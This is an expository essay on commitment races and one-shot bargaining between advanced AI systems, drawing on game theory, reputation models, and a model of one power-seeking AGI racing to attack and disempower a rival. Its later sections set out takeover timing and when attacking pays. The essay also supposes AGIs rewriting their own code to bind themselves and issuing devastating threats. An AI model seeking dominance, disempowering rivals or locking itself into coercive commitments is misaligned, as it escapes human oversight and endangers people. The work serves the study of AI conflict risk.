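# Which advanced AI deployment scenarios create one-shot, high-stakes bargaining

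## What a commitment race is and which conditions it needs

In a commitment race, each party to a bargain gains by binding itself to a demand before the others do, so all of them bind themselves sooner, and with less knowledge, than they would collectively prefer. A commitment is a step that binds a party to a future action, such as refusing any offer below a set share, and that is hard to undo. If two parties commit to incompatible demands, such as 60% each of the same resource, the bargaining fails because neither can back down, and both end up with something they like less than an agreement they could have reached.

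Some researchers who study advanced AI worry about commitment races because software may be able to bind itself far more firmly than people can, and because AI systems may one day bargain over very large stakes for states, firms or themselves. Whether they would race depends on how people develop and deploy them. A system with no rival has nobody to race against, and two systems that can see each other's commitments immediately are unlikely to lock in conflicting demands without knowing it.

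The idea behind commitment races comes from *An Essay on Bargaining*, in which Schelling (1956) observed that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he will not pay it, and a seller who knows this can take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. In that culture, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But if the parties bargain by letter, each is bound on signing, while the other learns of the offer only when the letter arrives. Both may then sign incompatible offers before reading the other's, and no sale takes place.

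### Kokotajlo's argument

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave the problem its current name and applied it to AI. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, starts from an agent he calls a consequentialist, using the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do. Such an agent chooses entirely by expected consequences and gives no weight to history. If a rival's malice has left it with two bad options, it takes the less bad one.

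Such an agent yields to any credible commitment it knows about, provided that yielding is less bad for it than fighting and it has no reputation to protect. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. Kokotajlo sums this up by calling consequentialists both cowards and bullies. An agent that commits early can largely dictate what a later one does, so each does better by committing early, even though all would do better if all waited. Committing early means committing before learning much about the other party or about bargaining itself.

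The standard model of a commitment race is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses face, and if neither does, they crash. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives the payoffs as 0 each if both swerve, −1 for a lone swerver and 1 for the driver who held course, and −10 each for a crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must now choose between −1 and −10. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. The game has two equilibria (outcomes in which neither driver gains by changing course alone) where exactly one driver swerves, and a third in which both choose at random. With these payoffs, each driver in the third equilibrium holds course one time in ten, so they crash in one game out of a hundred.

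Kokotajlo intends clock time only as a metaphor for who commits "first". Each agent learns about the other along its own timeline, and at any point it yields to the commitments it has learned of by then. Suppose A commits on Monday and B on Friday. If B has heard nothing of A in between, A's head start gives it no advantage and the two clash. If B worked out on Sunday what A was about to do, B is already the follower, though A has not yet committed. Schelling had noticed part of this when he observed that a party may have the advantage if others know that messages can't reach it, since no message can deter it. An agent in a race therefore has a motive to commit early and to avoid learning what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is worst among agents that bargain without contact, by predicting one another's reasoning, because the others then respond to what an agent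 thinks and bluffing is impossible.

A commitment race can go wrong even if neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems about as capable as people across most intellectual work) think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable formulas for a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for.

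The two formulas can produce quite different splits. Suppose A gains from every one of 100 units, while B gains only from the first 50 it receives. Nash's formula gives each 50. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each the same fraction of its best case, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so each gets two thirds of that, or 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B. If A has bound itself to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, they demand a total of 116.7 units out of 100, and each sees the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, the two meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

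### A worked example

A small model shows when committing pays. Two parties divide a pie worth 100. If neither commits, they split it evenly. If one commits to demanding 60 and the other does not, the committer gets 60 and the other 40. If both commit, both get nothing. The payoffs to one party are:

| | The other does not commit | The other commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back | 50 | 40 |
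| Committing to 60 | 60 | 0 |

The payoffs have the same order as in Chicken. Let p be the chance that the other party commits, and suppose neither party can see the other's choice before making its own.

Holding back yields 50(1 − p) + 40p = 50 − 10p.

Committing yields 60(1 − p) + 0p = 60 − 60p.

Committing is better when 60 − 60p > 50 − 10p, which is to say when 50p < 10, or p < 20%.

Now let a clash cost each side 100 instead of leaving it with nothing. Committing yields 60(1 − p) − 100p = 60 − 160p, the condition becomes 150p < 10, and the threshold falls to about 6.7%. In general, if the demand is d and a clash costs each side L, committing pays when

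p < (d − 50) / (50 + L).

So heavier losses do deter commitment. If each agent would lose 1,000 in a clash, the threshold for a demand of 60 falls to just under 1%. But the threshold never reaches zero, and an agent that is sure the other will not commit will itself commit, however large the loss from a clash. Suppose each agent would lose 100 in a clash and thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will commit. Each correctly calculates that, on this estimate, it can expect 52 from committing and 49.5 from holding back. Both then commit and lose 100, because their estimates of each other were badly wrong.

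In this formula, the threshold depends on the loss from a clash relative to the prize. Multiplying every number by a thousand leaves the threshold unchanged, so high stakes alone don't deter commitment. Bolder demands also justify bigger risks. If both parties are considering a demand of 90 and a clash would lose each of them 100, committing is worthwhile up to a 27% chance that the other does the same, because a party that hasn't committed gets only 10 when the other has.

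When agents are well informed, raising the losses from a clash reduces their average loss. If both agents estimate each other correctly and randomise as in the third equilibrium of Chicken, each commits with a probability equal to the threshold. When a clash leaves both with nothing, they clash 4% of the time and together lose 4 units on average. When each loses 100 in a clash, they clash about 0.4% of the time and lose about 1.3 units. The danger therefore comes from agents that commit before they have a decent estimate of what the other will do, which a race pushes them to do.

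### Binding too easily, and being unable to bind

People often confuse commitment races with another route to conflict that works in almost the opposite way. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) separate the two in a taxonomy in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. They build on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight, and ask how agents that maximise expected utility can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. Clifton sets out the taxonomy in one part of the work, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, where he gives three causes, apart from some edge cases that he considers implausible.

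- Private information. One side does not know how strong the other is or how willing to fight, and has no reliable way to find out. A country may judge it likely that its rival will fold quickly, attack on that judgement, and be wrong.
- Inability to commit. The parties would like to promise peace but cannot make the promise credible. Preventive war belongs here: a country that expects a power shift, a change in relative strength that favours its rival, may attack now because the rival cannot bind itself not to exploit the advantage later.
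- Miscoordination. Peaceful agreements exist, and nothing about strength or promises stands in the way, but the parties guess wrongly about what the other will do. Clifton's central example is a pair of incompatible commitments.

A commitment race is a form of miscoordination. Its parties can bind themselves too easily, whereas the parties to a preventive war cannot bind themselves to peace. Better tools for making binding promises would help a declining country and its rising rival avoid war, because the rival could commit to compensating the declining country or to limiting its own growth. But the same tools make it easier for two parties to lock in a clash when they are still guessing at each other's demands. Clifton warns of this and adds that a partial improvement in credibility might even lead to more threats being carried out, because it could embolden agents to make threats more often.

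Another of Fearon's explanations for war is that some stakes cannot be divided. Clifton's 2020 agenda largely sets it aside, following the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries that agree on their odds of winning a territory can award it by a lottery with those odds and avoid the losses of war. They still need some way to bind the loser to the result, so the problem is again one of commitment.

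### Would capable agents avoid it?

Kokotajlo argues that agents may commit while they are less wise than they will later become, because the incentive to commit early conflicts with the wish to think longer. This is a reply to the objection that any agent clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the bad outcome and choose a better commitment. Even AGIs wiser than people could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated. The argument seems right, but it doesn't establish how strong the incentive is, which depends on p in the worked example and on how soon the other side can learn of a commitment.

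A party can make a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to, such as demanding 60 unless the other side has made a clashing demand. This could avoid a clash, but the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, says in its April 2026 research agenda that it may not be enough. An AI might prefer an unconditional demand because it expects a rival who sees the escape clause to exploit it by demanding a lot. Clifton is a little more hopeful. He suggests layers of conditional commitments, in which a clash at one level sends the parties to another round of bargaining at the next. He also points to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

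Another answer is to refuse unfair demands some of the time. Clifton's list of proposals for more careful bargaining includes one by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. In the worked example, a party that regards 50 as fair accepts a demand for 60 with a probability just under five sixths. The committer then expects slightly less than 50 and would have done better to ask for a fair share. This removes the gain from committing first, but bargaining breaks down about one time in six whenever somebody makes the demand anyway. The policy deters only a rival that foresees it before committing. An agent that has already committed because it expected the other party to give in will hold to its demand, even if bargaining then breaks down.

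Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are rather rare in human society. He replies that an AGI could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, that it could more easily convince others of the commitment, and that some AGIs may be harder to retaliate against than any person. These are reasons to doubt the comparison with people, but they do not show how likely a clash is, and he does not claim that they do. He does not think disastrous commitments are the default outcome, but he argues that the stakes justify far more thought than the problem has had. He describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and he is not certain the problem is a big one. In a note added in September 2020, he ranks it among the most important things to be thinking about, which is compatible with a low probability of disaster.

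### The conditions

Put together, the argument and the model give six conditions.

1. Two or more parties can hurt each other, or at least deny each other something they want. A world in which several actors can do this is multipolar; in a unipolar world one actor or AI system can overrule all the rest.
2. The parties have the power to bind themselves.
3. There is a verification delay, a stretch of time between one party's locking in a commitment and the other's being able to confirm it.
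4. The parties disagree over the split, or over what would count as a fair one.
5. A clash brings losses too large to recover from.
6. The parties have a low continuation value, meaning that they expect to gain little from all their later dealings if the relationship survives this one.

Mutual harm, binding power, delay and disagreement make a clash possible. How bad the clash is depends on how much of the loss is irrecoverable, and a low continuation value removes one of the main reasons for restraint.

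People and institutions differ greatly in how well they can bind themselves. Schelling stressed that commitments are hard to establish and that the parties themselves may be unsure how strong they are. The buyer's bet in his example can fail because the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the possibility of an AI deploying a successor bound to instructions that others can audit, and this might rule out such a release. Agents can also act as if committed without ever choosing to commit. Clifton describes agents so unforgiving that they would rather punish a counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences behave as though they had made incompatible commitments. He thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder forms also narrow the range of deals that an agent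 prefers to a fight.

The verification delay recreates the problem in Schelling's letters. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before they can verify what the other has done. A shorter delay helps each side see the other's commitment in time to avoid a clash, but it also makes committing more worthwhile. Clifton notes that a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it happen.

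The worked example can show both effects. In the version where a clash leaves both parties with nothing, if half of the rivals who would otherwise have committed learn of the first party's commitment in time and yield to it, committing is the better choice whenever p is below 50%, up from 20%. Each commitment is then less likely to end in a clash, but more agents will want to make one. The worst arrangement is probably one in which commitments are certain to become visible, but only late.

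Demands can also stay hidden because the other side observes them imprecisely. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a claimant who takes some share of a resource and a responder who receives only a noisy signal of how much. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though the two know each other's preferences. If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more than the whole resource, so the responder has to fight after some signals. Noisier signals mean more conflict, and in the best equilibrium the risk vanishes as observation becomes perfect. Neither side in this model races to commit, so it supports only the narrower claim that observing the other side's demand poorly is dangerous in itself.

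Unlike the other conditions on the list, heavy losses discourage commitment, as the formula shows. Irrecoverable losses are still on the list because a party must survive a clash to learn from it, correct its estimates and bargain differently the next time.

Bargaining is one-shot when the parties expect no later dealings valuable enough to affect how they behave now. They may meet again, as long as the present stakes far outweigh anything that could follow. Kokotajlo says that in ordinary life the stakes are usually low enough for reputation to dominate, and even an agent that looks only at consequences will not give a bully its lunch money if that invites more bullying. He expects concern for reputation to be a weaker check on giving in among AGIs, partly because their threats can be more devastating, and partly because an AGI may not believe that it lives among other powerful agents who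 will bully it if it shows weakness.

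## How much repetition it takes to restrain a hard bargainer

Later dealings restrain an agent when it stands to lose more in them than a hard demand gains it now. Suppose that pressing a committed demand brings an agent G more in the present round than a fair settlement would, and that the other party then refuses to cooperate with it ever again. Cooperation would have been worth s to the agent in every later round. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to each round relative to the one before. This weight is below 1 if the agent is impatient, if the next round might never take place, or both. The cooperation it loses is worth

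ds + d²s + d³s + … = ds / (1 − d),

so the agent does better to hold back when

G ≤ ds / (1 − d).

If s is 1 and d is 0.95, the right-hand side, the continuation value, is 19. In the earlier example of a pie worth 100, a party that committed would get 60 instead of an even 50. That gain of 10 is less than 19, so the party holds back. If it could take the whole pie, it would gain 50, and the prospect of losing 19 would not stop it.

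If d is only the probability that another round takes place, d/(1 − d) is the expected number of further rounds. Deterring a gain of 10 therefore takes ten expected further rounds, and deterring a gain of 50 takes fifty. If the present prize is worth a thousand ordinary rounds, d has to be about 0.999.

Repetition restrains the agent only if the relationship is likely to survive. Suppose the present encounter has a 60% chance of ending it whatever the agent does, perhaps because one side may not come out of the crisis intact. The future value at stake then falls to 40% of 19, or 7.6, and a gain of 10 becomes worth taking. If every later round carried the same 60% risk, d would fall to 0.38 and the continuation value to about 0.6. So whether bargaining is one-shot depends on how large the present stakes are relative to the later ones and on whether the relationship is likely to last, much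 more than on how many meetings are scheduled.

The inequality assumes the harshest possible reply, which game theorists call grim trigger. A player using it cooperates as long as everyone else does, and after the first breach never cooperates again. Milder punishment deters less. If the victim stays away for five rounds and then forgives, the agent loses only 4.3, and the victim would have to stay away for fifteen rounds to deter a gain of 10. Even Kokotajlo's consequentialist, which gives no weight to history, can use grim trigger, because once each side expects the other to refuse cooperation, refusing is the best either can do.

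### Names, witnesses and last rounds

Others can punish an agent for its past behavior only if it has a persistent identity. If it loses 2 by returning under a new name, it never loses more than 2 from a bad reputation, however long the future is. In markets for software agents, an agent may lose little by changing its identity.

When two parties seldom meet again, restraint has to come from third parties who hear what happened. If they have only an even chance of hearing, the expected loss falls from 19 to 9.5, so a gain of 10 is again worth taking. The speed of the news matters too. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Conitzer points out that models of repeated games commonly assume that everyone observes an agent's behaviour instantly. He and Catherine Moon studied what happens when news travels through a social network. In their experiments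 on random networks, the population switched abruptly between complete cooperation and complete defection, depending on how much cooperation was worth and how heavily the agents weighed the future.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives a formula for how much delay an agreement can stand. A state earns z a year by keeping the agreement and a larger amount, a, by cheating on it. The other side notices after a lag of Δ years, cooperation ends for good, and the cheat then loses c a year. If the state discounts the future at a rate r, it keeps the agreement when

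rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

In this example, a = 2, c = 0.5, the discount rate is 5% a year, and the agreement is worth 1 a year in total. A state that receives half of that will keep its word if the other side would notice cheating within about ten years, while a state that receives a fifth will do so only if the other side would notice within about six and a half. Lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the party with the smaller share has more reason to break them.

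A known last round can remove restraint altogether. The standard illustration is the economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox, which Kreps and Wilson restate and try to resolve in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). A chain store faces possible rivals one after another. Suppose a rival that stays out gets 0 and the store earns 2. If the rival enters and the store makes room for it, the rival gains ½ and the store gets 0. If the store starts a price war instead, the rival loses ½ and the store loses 1.

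When the last rival enters, the store has no later rivals to scare off by fighting, so it makes room. A price war against the second-to-last rival could not change that, so the store makes room there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier rival. Every rival can work this out, so they all enter and the store never fights, though one would expect it to fight the first few to scare off the rest. Cooperation fails in the same way between two parties who know which of their deals will be the last. Neither has a reason to behave well in that deal, so good behaviour in the one before earns nothing, and so on back to the first.

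Kreps and Wilson found that this result depends on the rivals being completely certain of the store's motives. Suppose instead that they see a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. With the payoffs above, a rival enters only if it sees at least an even chance that the store will make room. If one enters and the store fights anyway, the rivals' estimate of the chance that it enjoys price wars at least doubles. An estimate of one in a thousand can double only about ten times before it reaches certainty. An ordinary store therefore has good reason to fight while many rivals remain, and nobody enters as long as more than ten encounters are left.

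Even less doubt can be enough. Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with observing that the store can still deter rivals who all know it dislikes price wars, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) likewise concludes that a firm facing several possible entrants may rationally fight the early ones at a loss, because its reputation deters others. Real parties are rarely certain of each other's motives, so a known last round damages reputation less than Selten's argument suggests.

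### How repetition can reward stubbornness

The chain store, though, uses its reputation to bully. Kreps and Wilson also consider a store that discounts later profits, and find that it gives up at the first challenge only if its discount factor, d, is below 1/(a + 1), where a is the profit from a market without a rival. This is the restraint inequality rearranged. A fight costs 1 now and protects a in each later market, so if a is 2, fighting pays whenever d is above one third. A long future, which restrains an agent that expects others to punish aggression, therefore encourages aggression in an agent that expects them to give in.

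Repetition does not settle which of these expectations will prevail. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it, and many of these outcomes are lopsided. Conitzer uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If the game repeats indefinitely, full cooperation can be sustained by grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever, whenever the discount factor d is at least 0.5.

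Suppose A insists on defecting in every third round while B always cooperates, and threatens to defect forever if B refuses. A averages 2.33 a round and B averages 1.33. Permanent conflict would give B only 1 a round, so B goes along if d is at least about 0.83. Greater patience therefore allows extortion as well as fair cooperation, and both are stable at 0.95. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* uses the folk theorem to argue that an agent that commits first can control the behaviour of later ones even in a repeated game where reputation matters.

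When several arrangements would be stable once adopted, each party has a reason to hold out for the one it prefers. Torges makes this point in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* about two AI developers who need compatible systems but prefer different ways of making them compatible. Once both have adopted an arrangement, neither gains by departing from it, so they don't need to monitor or enforce it. But if they choose again with each new release, a developer may forgo coordination now in the hope that the other will accept its preferred arrangement later.

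Suppose a developer gets 3 a round under its preferred arrangement, 2 under the other side's, and 0 if they fail to coordinate. If it gives in now, it gets 2 in this round and every later one. If it holds out for one round, it loses 2, but it gains an extra 1 in each later round if the other side then gives way. With d at 0.95, those later gains are worth 19, so holding out is worthwhile if the chance that the other side will yield is more than about 10.5%. With d at 0.5, they are worth only 1, so holding out is never worthwhile.

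Torges also describes how repetition could help. If two laboratories' early systems interact badly, the laboratories might adjust later releases until the systems interact well, even without understanding what went wrong. This requires the early failures to be mild enough to survive.

Fearon's model shows how long a standoff can last. Two states must choose between two agreements, each of which favours one of them, and they get no benefit from cooperation until one gives way. In equilibrium neither knows when the other will quit, and each is indifferent between conceding and waiting a little longer. If the states don't settle at once, the expected delay is

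g / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − g]),

where g is the difference between a state's better and worse share, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement. Suppose the choice is between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, and each state loses 0.1 a year while they argue. At a discount rate of 5% they can expect to wait four years, and at 1% they can expect to wait twenty. If the choice is between 80–20 and 20–80, the expected delays are twenty years and a hundred.

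More patient states hold out longer because the better share is worth more to them and delay hurts them less. As long as neither is likely to concede at the very start, each can expect no more from the standoff than it would have got by conceding immediately. In the 60–40 case that is 40 units out of 100, whereas an immediate coin toss would have given each an average of 50. Together they waste a fifth of the total whatever the discount rate, but if they are patient, that waste may mean decades without cooperation.

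Fearon thinks this explains the early Cold War arms competition better than theories that treat a long future as simply good for cooperation. The political scientist Duncan Snidal had earlier noticed that repetition might make states care more about who gets what, but he expected the stability of coordination to usually outweigh this. In Fearon's model, states bargain hard only when both agreements would be enforceable, because they have no reason to bargain seriously if neither would hold.

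### When both sides may be obstinate

Kreps and Wilson also let the store doubt the motives of a single rival that it meets repeatedly. Each side now has a reputation to protect, and the result resembles repeated Chicken, in which both keep fighting for a while even if doing so is almost certain to hurt them in the short run. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) turn this idea into a theory of how two parties divide a pie. Each party has some probability, z, of being obstinate, meaning it always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An ordinary party can pretend to be obstinate, but it effectively loses once it stops pretending, so each waits for the other to give in.

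Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of notes on the model, gives a simple formula for how quickly they crack. If party 1 demands a share α₁, party 2 demands α₂, and party 2 discounts the future at a rate r₂, then party 1 gives way at the rate

λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1).

The numerator is what party 2 loses per year by not accepting party 1's offer, and the denominator is what party 2 gains if party 1 concedes. Party 1 has to concede at the rate that leaves party 2 indifferent between accepting and waiting.

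If both demand 60 out of 100 and discount at 5% a year, each gives way at a rate of 10% a year, and the standoff lasts about five years on average. An ordinary party can expect the equivalent of 40. In the opening section's example, two parties that both committed to 60 got nothing because neither could back down. Here nearly every party can back down, so a clash usually delays agreement rather than preventing it. Only two truly obstinate parties never agree, which happens once in ten thousand encounters if z is 1%.

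This model also penalises greed. Suppose party 2 demands 70 and party 1 demands 60. Party 1 would get only 30 by conceding, while party 2 would get 40, so party 1 loses less by waiting. Party 2 therefore has to concede at the very start with some probability, which is about 68% when z is 1% and 90% when z is one in ten thousand. Abreu and Gul show that delay and waste disappear as obstinacy becomes very unlikely. If the parties can also choose from many demands to pretend to be stuck on, each ends up with a share inversely proportional to its impatience. A party that discounts at 2% gets two thirds of the total when the other discounts at 4%, and equally patient parties split it evenly.

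In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) had people play a laboratory version of the game that included obstinate types. Subjects imitated those types, though some seemed to do the opposite and made accommodating demands from the start. The results matched the theory qualitatively, which gives the mechanism some support but leaves open whether AI systems would bargain in the same way.

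The good outcome in Abreu and Gul's limit depends on true obstinacy being rare. A commitment race would make it common, because agents in a race try to become unable to back down. If 30% of the agents on each side had really bound themselves to demanding 60, 9% of encounters would never reach agreement.

### Reputation among copies and successors

Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting reputation to matter less among AGIs apply to different parts of the restraint inequality. An AGI that is hard to retaliate against doesn't lose much of s by bullying others. His point about devastating threats concerns the victim, which faces a similar calculation. If the victim loses L by resisting now but avoids losing s to bullying in each later round, it should resist when L ≤ ds/(1 − d). With the numbers used above, it would resist a threatened loss of 10 but give in to one of 50. An AGI that doesn't believe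 there are other powerful agents around to bully it has no reason to worry about looking weak, so its s is close to zero.

One reply is that an AI model could have more reputation to protect than any person does. Conitzer contrasts an idealised human, who acts in one place at a time, with software that can run the same instructions in many places at once. If a hundred copies of a model each have a relationship worth 1 a round, and everyone treats one copy's conduct as evidence about all of them, a single act of bullying puts 1,900 at risk instead of 19. The reputation might also pass to successor models and so last longer than a human career.

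This works only if the bullying copy cares what happens to the others. Conitzer asks whether a network of self-driving cars is one agent or many, and whether each car should act for its own passenger. If it should, the passenger gets the whole gain from an aggressive manoeuvre, while the loss of trust mostly hurts other people's cars. The manufacturer would bear more of that harm and might restrain the cars, but the copies would not restrain themselves.

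Other parties also have to believe that past conduct predicts future conduct, which is doubtful when developers keep changing their models. Suppose each round carries a 5% chance that a new version replaces the old one and starts with a clean record. For a single copy, d then drops from 0.95 to about 0.90 and the continuation value from 19 to about 9.3, so a gain of 10 is once again worth taking. A model's reputation carries over to its successors only to the extent that others hold them responsible for what it did.

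Even when many dealings count together, their effect can depend on who has the upper hand in each. In other work with Moon, Conitzer considers two people who serve on two committees, each with a chair. Repetition cannot sustain cooperation in either committee alone. Linking the committees makes cooperation possible if each person chairs one, but not if the same person chairs both. By analogy, a hundred linked relationships might do little to restrain a model that has the upper hand in all of them.

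Having many copies also gives a model more reason to be stubborn. If one copy gives in to a threat, everyone who deals with the other copies may learn that threats work on them too. A copy that cares about the others could therefore accept a loss of 50, or even 1,000, to avoid looking weak. Two widely deployed models that both reasoned this way could get into a very long standoff over something small.

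The reply is therefore strongest against Kokotajlo's point that an AGI may not see itself as living among others who will judge it, because a widely deployed model has many dealings in which its reputation matters. It is weaker against his point about devastating threats, since one clash could disable all the copies at once. If the present encounter has a 99.5% chance of ending all hundred relationships whatever the model does, only 9.5 of the 1,900 is still at stake, so a gain of 10 is enough to make bullying worthwhile.

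## Whether development leaves one dominant system or several

Commitment races need at least two parties that can hurt each other, so the risk of one depends heavily on how many comparable powers remain as AI develops. According to polarity theory in international relations, the number of powers is the most important influence on the stability of a system of states. Besides unipolar and multipolar systems, the Hoover Institution describes bipolar ones, in which two superpowers force everyone else to choose between them. Unipolar systems have been the rarest of the three.

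For AI, Clifton's 2020 agenda begins with a presumption in favour of one dominant actor, because conflict becomes less likely as such an actor becomes more likely, at least after it has achieved dominance. The presumption doesn't cover the time before that, when rivals can see the lead growing and may try to stop it. Clifton also doubts that the matter is so simple, because scholars disagree about which distributions of power among states are more stable. He cites, among others, Karl Deutsch and David Singer, who argued in 1964 that more powers make for more stability, and Kenneth Waltz, who argued the same year that two superpowers are safer than many. More recently, the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) found little evidence that multipolarity is worse for US interests than the alternatives.

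This research applies only loosely to AI. A state can be the sole superpower while others have nuclear weapons that could devastate it, so the condition of mutual harm still holds. An AI system that could overrule everyone would be more completely dominant than any state has been.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a single system is to end up in control, given that at least one power-seeking AGI exists. They model this as a race between the first AGI and the second. The first attacks as soon as it can, because it gains by disabling any rival that could obstruct its plans. The second expects this and prepares a defence as soon as it can.

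An attack, in their sense, permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence, and a completed defence always holds. Takeoff begins when an AGI comes into existence. It ends once the AGI is pursuing its goals autonomously and is capable of planning and carrying out an attack or a defence. The model has four durations:

- takeoff time (TT), the same for both AGIs;
- lag time (LT), from the start of the first takeoff to the start of the second;
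- attack time (AT), which an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack;
- defence time (DT), which it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

If the first takeoff starts on day 0, the leader can attack by day TT + AT, and the laggard's defence is ready on day LT + TT + DT. The leader ends up alone when TT + AT < LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides, so the condition is

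AT < LT + DT.

This favours the leader, because the laggard has to defend faster than the leader attacks by enough to make up for its late start. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even with no lag at all. If the lag is longer than the attack time, it wins before the laggard has finished its takeoff. Four of the six possible orderings therefore guarantee a unipolar outcome:

| Ordering | Example probability | Outcome |
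|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | 0.70 | Leader alone |
| LT > DT > AT | 0.20 | Leader alone |
| DT > AT > LT | 0.01 | Leader alone |
| DT > LT > AT | 0.01 | Leader alone |
| AT > LT > DT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact durations |
| AT > DT > LT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact durations |

The probabilities are Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustration of what someone might believe if they expect a lag of months, an attack time of days, and a defence time about half as long. The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome because the remaining 0.08 could go either way. For instance, if attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the leader wins because the laggard's defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If scarce resources lengthen attack and defence by half, to 150 and 75 days, the laggard's defence is ready on day 126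 and it survives.

The two philosophers also treat the durations as normally distributed. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the leader almost certainly ends up alone. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the probability of that outcome falls to about 0.3%. It is so low partly because they assume little uncertainty, with standard deviations of 3 days for lag and attack time and 1 day for defence time. Raising the standard deviation of the attack time to 10 days lifts the probability to about 13%. Nobody can estimate to within a few days how long one AGI would need to disable another, so results close to 0% or 100% deserve suspicion.

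### What the result assumes

In the basic model the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose by expected utility. If V is the value of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one, N the value of leaving the rival alone, and p the leader's estimate of its chance of success, it attacks when

p > (N − F) / (V − F).

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the leader (V) and not attacking is worth 50 (N). If a failed attack leaves the leader with 0 (F), it needs better than even odds to attack. If F is 45, only slightly worse than not attacking, a chance of about 9% is enough. A leader that is 92% sure of success holds back only if F is below −525. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that one should nearly always expect an attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of valuable trade.

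They also drop the assumptions that there are only two AGIs and that each knows whether it is ahead. An AGI that may be behind has more reason to defend, because a rival could strike before its own attack is ready. More rivals make dominance harder, since the leader has to beat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 92% chance of beating each of five rivals, it would defeat all five about 66% of the time.

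Four other assumptions stay in place throughout: outcomes are certain once the durations are fixed, there is only one round, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, and the sides do not bargain. The last matters most here. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with Fearon's explanations of war, arguing that a laggard has no reason to make concessions because the leader would still gain by attacking after receiving them. That argument holds only if the leader cannot bind itself to keep the peace. An AGI that could bind itself would make agreement possible, but it would also have the ability that a commitment race requires.

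The model can therefore help show whether a second party survives long enough to bargain, but not how the two would bargain. Nor is it evidence that the encounter would be one-shot, because that is one of its starting assumptions. The reason for the assumption is that the first interaction will probably settle whether one system or several remain.

Some of their advice also depends on the AGIs not bargaining. They suggest keeping AGIs ignorant of each other's capabilities, so that a leader is less confident of winning. But when parties can make deals, this kind of ignorance is one of the causes of war that Fearon identifies.

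### Does the speed of takeoff really drop out?

Surprisingly, takeoff time has no effect in this model. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the shape of a takeoff matters a great deal. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which the system itself drives most of its further improvement, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. Bostrom thinks this would give the first project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals.

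Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the takeoff changes neither the lag nor the time needed to attack or defend. But they also acknowledge that this reply depends on certain outcomes. Economists who study conflict often make the chance of victory depend on the resources each side commits, for example

C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ),

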